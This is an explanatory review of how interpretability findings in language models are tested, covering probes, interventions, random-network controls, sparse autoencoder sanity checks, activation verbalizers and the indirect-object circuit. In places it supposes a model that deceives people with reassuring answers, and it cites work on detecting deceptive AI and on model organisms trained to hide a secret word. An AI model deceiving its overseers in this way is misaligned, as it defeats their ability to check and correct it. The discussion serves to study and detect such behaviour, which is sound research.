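# How researchers judge whether interpretability results can be trusted and whether they matter

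## What does an interpretability result claim, and why is it hard to check?

Interpretability studies what information a neural network holds at each stage of its computation and how the network gets from an input to an output. Most of the field now works on language models, which take in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and score every token that might come next. Engineers choose a model's design and training algorithm, but they do not write the procedure that produces the scores. That procedure comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights can look up every number and repeat every computation exactly, but the numbers mean almost nothing to a human reader. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch most relevant here, tries to work out from these numbers the causes and steps behind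 the output.

Much of the interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. A model that had learned to deceive people could give reassuring answers to all their questions, and many researchers have hoped that its internal computation would be harder to fake than its words. But examining that computation is of little use unless people can trust the results.

### The basic terms

For example, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, in two families of small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023). They wrote one-line film reviews from a template and had the model complete the verdict. Each review contained an adjective and a verb that were either both favourable ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both unfavourable ("horrible", "hated").

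At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activations*. In the smallest GPT-2 model, each list has 768 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space. A *direction* is a line in that space that a researcher claims represents a concept. One way to find a sentiment direction is to subtract the average activations on unfavourable adjectives from the average on favourable ones.

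A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, here "favourable" or "unfavourable". The weights of a simple probe form a direction. Tigges and colleagues tried five ways of finding the sentiment direction, including a probe. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five resulting directions pointed much the same way, with pairwise similarities of 73% to 99%, compared with at most 2.4% for a random direction.

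In an *intervention*, researchers change a model's activations or weights and observe the effect on its output. If *h* is an activation and *v* is a direction of length one, *steering* changes *h* to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. *Ablation* removes either a whole component of the network or only the part of an activation that lies along the direction, which leaves *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*. *Patching* replaces values with those from another input. For example, the model might run on a hostile review with the sentiment component it had on a friendly one. To measure the effect of steering, *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) takes the log-probability of the answer "positive" minus that of "negative", and compares this margin after steering in opposite directions.

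The network's parts include attention heads, which move information between tokens. A *circuit* is a subset of the parts that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Tigges and colleagues described a circuit of nine heads for the film reviews in GPT-2 small. Some of these heads copy sentiment from the adjective and verb onto the later word "movie". Others read from all of these words and write to the final position, where the model produces its verdict. *Faithfulness* is how closely such an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour when run in place of the model.

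Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can be trained without anyone picking a concept in advance or supplying labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is called a *latent*, and researchers name it afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. For example, they might name a latent "favourable review" if it is active mostly on praise.

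### One finding at four strengths

"The model has a sentiment direction" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | What it amounts to for sentiment | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | The activations hold enough information to tell praise from complaint | Accuracy on texts that played no part in finding the direction |
| Effect | Changing the activations along the direction changes the verdict | Interventions, with a random direction for comparison |
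| Procedure | The model reaches the verdict by these steps | Interventions on each step, and evidence against rival routes |
| Use | Knowing this lets people do something they want done | A measured result on a task, set against simpler methods |

To test the reading claim, Tigges and colleagues took ordinary web text, picked out the tokens at the two extremes of each direction, and had GPT-4 label them. The directions agreed with the labels 78% to 89% of the time, though people gave GPT-4's labels only a cursory check. That is decent evidence that the information is there, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a probe that separates two emotions well has found a difference in the activations, but pushing along it may or may not change the emotional tone of the text. An older case went against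 the stronger claim that the model uses the information. Researchers had found a single, now famous "sentiment neuron" in a text-predicting network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recount that when another team ablated it, the network labelled sentiment almost as well as before.

The sentiment direction did better. Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment component between paired reviews in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their best direction flipped the model's verdict on every template review and on 53.5% of pairs of real film reviews, while a random direction flipped under 1%. The probe's direction flipped 86.4% on the template reviews but only 16.8% on the real ones. In the reading test, which used GPT-2 small, the probe had scored 89%, against 86% for the direction that later flipped the most. The two tests used different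 models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the direction that scores best on a reading test may not be the one that most effectively changes the model's verdict.

A claim about procedure needs still more evidence. If patching a set of heads changes the verdict, those heads are enough to shift it under the conditions tested, but other heads might do the same job or take over if these were missing. It helps to test an intermediate step directly, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised that link, or it might first identify the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the internal features they had labelled "Texas" and activated those for "California", the answer became "Sacramento",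 which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce. They concluded that the model uses the two-step route, but that a shortcut operates alongside it. They had drawn their diagram of the steps from a more readable replacement model that only approximates Haiku, so they treated the diagram as a hypothesis and ran the swap in Haiku itself.

Usefulness is partly independent of the rest. A sentiment direction would be useful if, for instance, it flagged abusive replies better or more cheaply than an ordinary text classifier. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of some networks that judge arthritis from knee X-rays by first predicting a set of concepts chosen by doctors. Performance improved significantly when experts made corrections. However, experts have to supply the concepts, which rarely carry over to another task.

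### How claims grow in the writing

Researchers most easily blur weaker and stronger claims in their choice of verb. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using a three-rung ladder from the theory of causality. The lowest rung is associations (A goes with B), the second is interventions (changing A changes B), and the top is counterfactuals (for this very input, B would have been different had A been different). Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. For example, a probe supports the claim that "sentiment is decodable from this layer", but researchers write that "the model encodes sentiment". When patching supports the claim that "these heads affect the verdict", they write about "the circuit for sentiment", and "the" implies that there is no other such circuit, which nobody has tested. Tigges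 and colleagues, whose experiments are more thorough than most, also write that sentiment "is represented linearly" and refer to "the circuit responsible" for the task. Joshi and colleagues' scheme puts both wordings on the top rung.

Joshi and colleagues graded 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The figure fell to 47% when they excused phrases that may only be convention. Most of these claims went one rung too far, typically by describing a patching result as a mechanism, but about one claim in eight made a top-rung claim from correlational evidence. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest rate of overclaiming and applied papers the lowest. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so lack of space does not explain the problem.

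Language models did the grading, and the scheme scored a hedged claim ("may encode") as if it had no hedge. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One of the papers they used to calibrate the grading was worded more strongly than its evidence supported, but several groups had replicated its results. The audit measures how easily a reader who sees only the summary could believe more than the evidence supports.

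### Why it is easy to be fooled

Overstated wording does more damage when errors are slow to come to light, as they often are in interpretability, because nobody knows the right answer. Complete access to the system does not solve this problem. Researchers once applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the 6502, an early microprocessor whose design engineers fully understand. They removed parts, charted which parts responded to what, and looked for simple patterns in the activity. The resulting explanations were plausible but missed how the chip works. This failure could be noticed because the chip's design was known, but a language model has no such design to compare against.

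Analysts can also reach different conclusions depending on the methods they choose. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens when researchers look for a circuit in GPT-2 small, using the much-studied task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Finding a circuit for this task involves choices such as the search algorithm, the kind of ablation and the score for judging candidates. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of options, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit that passed the preset threshold. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour sits and how widely it spreads. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers,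 and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

Part of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, since some settings produce much larger circuits than others. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and looked only at the layers, the rate of disagreement dropped to 27.1%. Circuits of equal size also agreed more than random sets of parts did, so the methods were detecting something real. The study covers one small model and one task, and the results could be better or worse for larger models. Still, analysts who try a few reasonable settings and publish the clearest circuit can mislead both readers and themselves without doing anything the field considers improper.

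Research on capabilities, the effort to make models better at tasks, has public benchmarks that catch this kind of mistake. When someone proposes a new way to train an image classifier, other people test it on a benchmark, and if accuracy does not improve, researchers drop the idea, however good the story behind it was. This lets them work fast with weak statistics and still end up with methods that work. Interpretability has no public score for how well someone has understood a network. Saliency maps, single neurons and SAEs each drew great enthusiasm before follow-up work exposed serious weaknesses. On this argument, people who bring the fast habits of capabilities research to interpretability lose the benchmarks that made those habits safe, so they have to build their own checks and ask before publishing which test would show them wrong.

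One way to check interpretability methods is to test them on networks whose contents are known, including *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. This helps, but researchers cannot be sure that a network trained in the ordinary way learned the algorithm they had in mind. They can force the network to use that algorithm, but then a method that works on it may not work on a network trained normally. A good score on such a test is evidence that a method works, but it is weaker evidence than a good score on image recognition is for an image classifier.

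### The obstacles of 2020, and which remain

In an early and fairly complete critique of interpretability research, Leavitt and Morcos complained above all that researchers seldom state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They also argued that vivid pictures give people a feeling of understanding even when the pictures are inaccurate. In their view, researchers rarely verify that their methods measure something the network depends on, do too little quantitative work, and hardly ever test whether explanations help the people they are meant for.

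The main example was the saliency map, a heat map over an image that is supposed to show which regions drove a network's decision. Many of the methods produced nearly the same map after researchers randomised the network's weights, so a map that highlights a cat's ears can look like an explanation without depending on what the network learned. In one experiment, people who saw such maps got no better at predicting the network's answers. Images generated to show what a neuron responds to most strongly can also mislead. For a neuron that responds to random static, a program that searches for the ideal input may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron in practice.

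They proposed making the hypothesis more specific and worked through an example. "Neurons that respond to one feature are the foundation of the network's function" is too vague for any result to count against it. "If such neurons matter, we should find some" is testable but nearly certain to succeed. "If they are necessary, ablating them should lower accuracy" specifies an experiment and a result that would count against the hypothesis. The strongest version predicts that the drop in accuracy will occur on images containing the feature and will be larger for more selective neurons. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the information is spread across many neurons, in which case ablating a direction that runs through them should lower accuracy more than ablating any single one. The sentiment findings fit the rival hypothesis, though they come from different networks. The famous sentiment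 neuron turned out to be nearly dispensable, whereas ablating the sentiment direction in Pythia removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy on real reviews.

Lee and colleagues revisited this critique in 2026. They see progress on the main complaint, because work built on interventions now tends to offer weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses, but they still regard attention heat maps as mostly aids to intuition. They find little progress on whether the methods track stable parts of the network. Intervening on a supposed feature often disturbs several behaviours at once, the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several different features can appear to drive the same behaviour, with no principled way to say which is the cause.

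The evidence may not settle what even a single feature means. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active on "doctor" and leads to the masculine form in Spanish could represent either being a doctor or being male. The model is biased if the neuron represents being a doctor, but not if it represents being male, and no example resembling the training texts can show which is correct.

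The reassessment then grades four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Probing passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two. SAEs fail on reproducibility. Networks with doctors' concepts built in are falsifiable but not predictive, and attention maps fail on all three. The grades are judgements without a measurement behind each one, and another researcher might change one or two. The complaint about missing numbers is probably the most outdated, since recent papers report many. But Mahale's results suggest that numbers alone don't prevent misleading results when researchers can choose the settings freely. Tests with human users play no part in the reassessment.

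### Whether it is true, and whether it matters

Besides asking whether a result is true, people who fund or practise interpretability as safety work ask whether it matters for *catastrophic risk*, the risk that AI systems cause harm on a very large scale, through misuse or by pursuing goals nobody intended. A result can meet either standard without meeting the other. The sentiment direction has better causal support than most findings, but it concerns the sentiment of film reviews, which has little bearing on catastrophic risk. A probe presented as detecting deception would bear directly on this risk, but it might be detecting something else, such as the style in which its training examples of lying were written.

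Researchers disagree about how much the question of whether a result matters depends on whether it can be trusted. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* treats interpretability as one useful safeguard among several, which lowers the standard any single result has to meet. Some researchers go further and would judge the work mainly by proxy tasks, which are scored tasks on today's models that stand in for goals concerning future models. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a proxy carries over only if the evidence rules out other explanations of the model's internals that are consistent with success on the proxy but failure at the real goal. Researchers would therefore still need to establish what is true of the model.

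## Would the method report the same finding in a network that has learned nothing?

When a method finds sentiment in a trained network, the network may have learned it during training. Or the method may have picked up something already in the text, or may find a pattern in anything it is run on. Researchers can separate these cases with a *null control*, in which they run the same method where there is nothing to find.

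Julius Adebayo and colleagues popularized the idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by testing the saliency maps described earlier. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned about cats should change in both tests. Maps made from plain gradients did change, but maps made with guided backpropagation, a popular variant, hardly did. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which involves no training, produces similar images.

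John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a related control for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe that predicts each word's part of speech from a model's activations may succeed because the model represents parts of speech, or because the probe has memorised the answer for each word. They therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Nothing in the language links words that share a random label, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

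Suppose a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a simple probe scores 95% and 71%. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 5 points, compared with 24 for the simple probe. Since the large probe can memorise 92% of random labels, it could have memorised the parts of speech too. The simple probe is worse at memorising, so its 95% is better evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech.

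### How to run the control

The first step is to decide what to randomise, which depends on the rival explanation. In the table, an *embedding* is the list of numbers a network assigns to each token before its first layer.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays intact | What an equally good score suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The labels, one per word | The trained network and the text | The probe can memorise the answers |
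| All the weights | The text and the network's design | The finding does not depend on training |
| All the weights except the embeddings | The text, the design and the learned embeddings | The later layers add nothing to the embeddings |
| The embeddings, with fresh noise every time a token appears | The trained weights of the later layers | The method finds patterns in anything |

The randomisation has to destroy the structure that researchers claim to have found. For example, randomly rotating the activation space takes very little compute and is a fair test of a claim about individual neurons. But it cannot test a claim about a direction, because the direction rotates with everything else and an ordinary linear probe scores the same as before.

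The second step is to run the same pipeline on the random networks, including every choice the researcher made. If the published score comes from the best of twelve layers, each random network's score must also come from the best of its twelve layers.

The last step is to compare. One random network might do well by luck, so researchers run many and count how many do at least as well as the trained one:

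*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If a probe reaches 85% on the trained network and 3 of 100 random networks match it, *p* is 4/101, or about 4%. With only twenty random networks, *p* can still fall below the usual 5% threshold, to 1/21, if none of them matches the trained network. The size of the gap matters too, because a trained network can score only slightly higher than every random one.

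### The dead salmon

This test comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its title from a 2009 brain-scan study. In that study, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was common at the time. The analysis identified parts of the fish's brain as predicting the emotions in the photographs. A scan yields many measurements, and the analysis didn't correct for how many it tested.

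The 2025 paper produces an equivalent with BERT, a language model often used for classifying text. A version of BERT with all its weights random processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some summary measures of its activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment at the 5% level, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would rule out the correlations, but it would not catch a probe that scores far above chance on a trained network and no higher than it does on a random one. The paper therefore ran three probing experiments and compared each with the same experiment on 100 randomised networks.

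In the first, probes read sentiment from trained BERT using 1,000 sentences. They beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the randomised ones at any layer. The trained network's advantage tended to grow in later layers, so a larger experiment might detect it.

The second experiment tested probes for parts of speech. The probes did well throughout the network compared with the usual baseline of always guessing the most common answer. But only the probes on the middle layers did noticeably better than probes on randomised networks, and by a much smaller margin.

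The third repeated a well-known result that language models represent geography. A probe on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the randomised networks kept the learned embeddings, which by themselves accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. By the last layer, the difference between the trained and random networks was well beyond chance. So the trained layers do add some geographic information, but much of the information the probe used was already in the embeddings.

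A probe that scores well above chance is weak evidence, by itself, that training added anything. These results do not overturn Tigges and colleagues' finding of a sentiment direction, because changing activations along that direction flipped the model's sentiment prediction, and a random network makes no meaningful prediction to flip.

### What a random network still contains

A probe can read sentiment from a network with random weights because the network still assigns each word its own list of numbers, which is the same every time the word appears. "Dreadful" therefore always affects the network's activations in a similar way, and the probe can learn from labelled examples to associate that pattern with complaints.

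*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of how this structure survives. Suppose an input is a sum of a few items from a long list, written *x* = *Dz*, where *z* records which items are present and each column of *D* is the direction for one item. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix *W* produces *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, so the same few items are present, each with a new direction. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in the paper's toy experiments these did not destroy the structure and sometimes seemed to sharpen it.

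When a finding fails the control, researchers can fairly reply that the failure does not show that the information is missing from the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its own result for parts of speech. The layers that did not beat the random networks still contain the information, because much of it was available from the embeddings and was preserved in later layers. But the failure does undermine the claim that training produced the finding, or that the network computes it.

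However, this reply supports only a much smaller claim, that a network's activations contain information about its input. That is hardly surprising, and people can usually get the same information by reading the input. For most purposes, the interesting quantity is how much the trained network adds to what a random one already provides.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap and colleagues ran the control on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the dictionaries of latents described earlier. They trained SAEs on the normal version and several randomised versions of each of a range of Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

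They scored the latents with a standard automatic procedure. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short explanation of what the latent responds to. The model then sees passages with certain words marked and judges, from the explanation alone, whether the marks show where the latent is active. The latent counts as interpretable if the model judges accurately.

On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. An earlier study of one-layer networks also found that these scores separated trained networks from random ones, so the problem seems to grow with model size. It may also be partly specific to language. Another team found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from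 trained chess-playing networks than from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because a useful concept in text often corresponds to a rare word, while a useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be rare.

But the latents from the two kinds of network differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy *H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is the share of its activity on token *t*. A latent active only on "film" scores 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens scores 3. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks it stayed low, so most of their latents detected only one or a few tokens. Such latents score well on interpretability because they are easy to explain. The noise control also had high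 entropy, so entropy is informative only together with an interpretability score.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the language model. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds. The team trained SAEs on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, with one of these parts restricted to random values. In their main comparison, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and normal ones scored 0.90. For picking out a concept such as sentiment with a single latent, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. For causal editing, where researchers try to change one fact about a city without disturbing others, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

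The closest matches mostly come from the mildest restriction, in which the directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. This still leaves substantial freedom, because a direction at exactly 0.8 can have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variation that the SAE could reproduce dropped to 0.58, compared with 0.85 for a normal SAE. With random encoders, only about 30% of latents got an interpretability score above 0.7. So training does improve these scores to some extent. The exception is picking out concepts, where one type of SAE with fully fixed directions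 scored 0.70, the same as its trained version.

The team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could check the SAEs' latents against them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of which were among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations well without finding the features that make them up. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and say they do not conclude that SAEs are worthless.

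### Searching through thousands of latents

Korznikov and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the strong result on picking out concepts: among tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with any given concept by chance. The salmon study had the same problem. Suppose a researcher tests 20,000 latents for a link with sentiment, and none is linked to it. A test at the 1% level will still pass about 200 of them, and a few of those may even have top examples that seem to fit.

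The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. Requiring *p* below 0.01/20,000, or 0.0000005, keeps the chance of any false hits to at most 1%, but weaker real links fail too. If the dictionary also contains 300 latents that do track sentiment, and all of them pass at the 1% level, the researcher has 500 hits without a correction, 40% of them false. With the strict threshold, perhaps 120 of the real ones pass, along with almost no false ones.

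Controlling the *false discovery rate* is a compromise in which the researcher accepts some false findings but limits their expected share of the list, say to 10%. In the imaginary dictionary, this might give a list of 280 latents, about 28 of them false. That works well for a researcher who plans to test each candidate further, but not for one who wants to publish a single latent as "the sentiment feature".

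*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied one such method, called *knockoffs*, to an SAE for the smallest Pythia model. For each latent, the method generates a fake that correlates with the other latents in the same way as the real one but carries no information of its own about sentiment. A classifier then learns to predict sentiment from the real latents and the fakes together. Each latent's score is the absolute value of its weight in the classifier minus the absolute value of its fake's weight.

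A latent with no link to sentiment is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of latents that lose badly is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have won by the same margin. For a 10% target, the method picks the smallest margin *t* at which

(1 + number of latents scoring −*t* or lower) / (number scoring *t* or higher) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar began with 32,768 latents, kept the 512 most active and ran the procedure on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The procedure selected 129 latents. For a list of that length, the rule allows at most 11 latents whose fakes outscore them by the same margin.

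Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry real signal and the rest are noise or spurious. The claim about the rest goes too far, since a latent can go unselected because its signal is weak or because another latent carries the same information. The 10% is an average over many repetitions, so it does not guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 are false. It also depends on how closely the fakes resemble the real latents. Enkhbayar drew the fakes from a bell-shaped distribution, which is only a rough match for latents that are supposed to be zero most of the time.

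Even a perfect correction would not show whether training produced a latent. Knockoffs test whether a latent is linked to the sentiment of the text, and a latent that detects the word "dreadful" is linked to it even if the network is random. Researchers who want to claim that training produced the latent also need a comparison with a random network.

### When the finding is a sentence

Several recent methods skip latents and labels and have a second language model describe an activation in English. Some also let the user ask that model questions about the activation. The output is easy to read, but the second model is good at producing plausible text whatever it receives. Its output might reflect the activation, or it might restate the input or draw on what the second model already knows.

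In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods for describing activations in words, using questions such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model while it reads a prompt, with no extra training, and LIT trains the describing model to answer questions about activations. As a control, the same kind of model got the original text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the control both averaged 64% correct, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral, the control scored higher than both methods, at 68% against 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. LIT on Llama did beat the control on a few kinds of question, such as which sport an athlete plays. But overall, a good score on this benchmark is no evidence that a method extracts any information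 beyond what is in the input text.

A describing model that isn't shown the input text could still answer from it, because activations contain so much of the text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. The ordinary model did about as well as LIT on most kinds of question. They also tested cases where the describing model had learned facts that the model under study had not. For example, if the model under study has never learned where Alice comes from, an answer naming her country must come from somewhere else. The describing models often answered from what they had learned in their own training.

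A simpler check replaces the activation with one from a different text and changes nothing else. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this for a method that ranks a fixed list of candidate concepts. If the ranking stays the same after the swap, it did not come from the activation. If the ranking changes, it depends on the activation, but the method might still only be recovering the text that produced the activation.

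*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which Anthropic presented in May 2026, have a form of this check built into their training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how one model turns an activation into an English description and another turns the description back into an activation. Both models are trained to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible, so a description that contained no information about the activation would score badly.

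A description can be good enough to identify an activation without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment by Chalnev in which the descriptions were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations, and Chalnev took the high figure mostly as a sign that the describing model worked well with the second model that reads its descriptions. The two models can work well together using wording that misleads a human reader. The describing model's initial training does not help make the descriptions true either, because it learns from summaries, written by Claude, of the text that precedes each activation. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted in yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, that the describing model could report structure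 the activation does not contain.

Two attempts to reduce such errors show how hard the errors are to check. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) added a short final round of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, although longer training of this kind made the descriptions vague. But these claims were checkable because the surrounding text settled them, so nobody needs the activation to learn what they say. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first reconstruct the source text and then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. This recovered more of the text's content than earlier methods did, by up to 17 percentage points, and users can inspect the intermediate text. However, the method does not try to describe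 what the model did with the text.

A better test needs something that is in the model but absent from the text. For this, researchers have built model organisms by training language models to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran NLAs made for the original models on twelve of these organisms, whose secrets were "moon", "ship" and "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. But an NLA that only recovered the text might guess the word from the hints, so this figure should be compared with how often an ordinary model guesses the word after reading the same conversation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described the difference between the organism's activations and the original model's, and recovered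 the word for most of its organisms. If both models process the same text, much of what the text contributes cancels out, and what remains comes mainly from the training that gave the organism its secret.

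## Does the model use what the researchers found?

Training can make a network represent information that it never uses. Suppose a layer computes only two numbers, *x* and *y*. The value of *x* is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, while *y* is 0 for every review. Later layers read only *y*. A probe on this layer could distinguish favourable from unfavourable reviews perfectly, but changing *x* would not affect the model's output.

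Real networks can contain such leftovers. In the language models discussed here, each layer adds its output to a running total that every later layer receives, so information that one layer needed can stay readable after the model has stopped using it. A property may also be readable only because it correlates with something else the model tracks, such as the length of a review.

Interventions can detect this. In the imaginary layer, ablating *x* has no effect, and neither does patching *x* from a favourable review into an unfavourable one. Steering is easier to misread because it can give a component values that no text produces. Adding 1 to *y* changes the verdict, although *y* never varies with sentiment and so cannot be how the model tells reviews apart. Patching a whole component uses only values that the component has on real inputs, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out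 in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

### Necessary or sufficient

A part of the model is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour suffers without it. It is *sufficient* if it can bring the behaviour about when the rest of the model lacks the relevant information. Patching can test both. Take a sentence that a model completes with "Mary" and an altered version with different names, and let *Y* be the model's preference for "Mary". Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define two effects that amount to the following:

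necessity = *Y*(original) − *Y*(original, with the part's value from the altered version)

sufficiency = *Y*(altered, with the part's value from the original) − *Y*(altered)

A part of a model can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, as when two parts do the same job and either is enough. A part can also be necessary but not sufficient if the model has to combine it with another, as when it adds two numbers stored in different places. A claim is stronger when it rests on both kinds of evidence, which is why researchers who trace refusals to a single direction have tried both removing it and adding it.

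### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model performs the name-completion task on which Mahale compared thousands of analyses. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." from 15 templates. One name occurs twice, and the right completion is the other name, the indirect object. For each sentence, they calculated a margin by subtracting GPT-2 small's score (or *logit*) for the repeated name from its score for the right name. The margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

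A model can solve the task with a simple procedure of finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* read from the first "John" and pass on its position. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the *name mover heads* from reading "John". The name movers read "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. Other heads supply the position of the first "John" by a different route, and two heads make the right name less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

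The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's contribution along one route through the network with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names, then checked how far the margin fell. In another test, of what the heads do, each name mover ranked a given name among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

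The team also tested the heads that detect the repetition. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that signalled a different position, the margin fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they used outputs from sentences with other names in the same positions, it fell less than 8% as much. So these heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and very little about which name it was.

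Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by ablating every head outside it. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, so they used *mean ablation*, which replaces the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes whatever depends on the particular names but keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. They did not ablate the *MLPs*, the components that process each token's activations separately. The model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26-head circuit describes only what the attention heads contribute.

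The team then applied three tests.

| Test | What it compares | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | The circuit's margin and the full model's | 3.10 against 3.56, or 87% |
| Completeness | The circuit and the model after both lose the same heads | Small gaps for most sets of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets found by search |
| Minimality | The circuit with and without one head, after losing certain other heads | Every head changes the margin by at least 1% of 3.56 |

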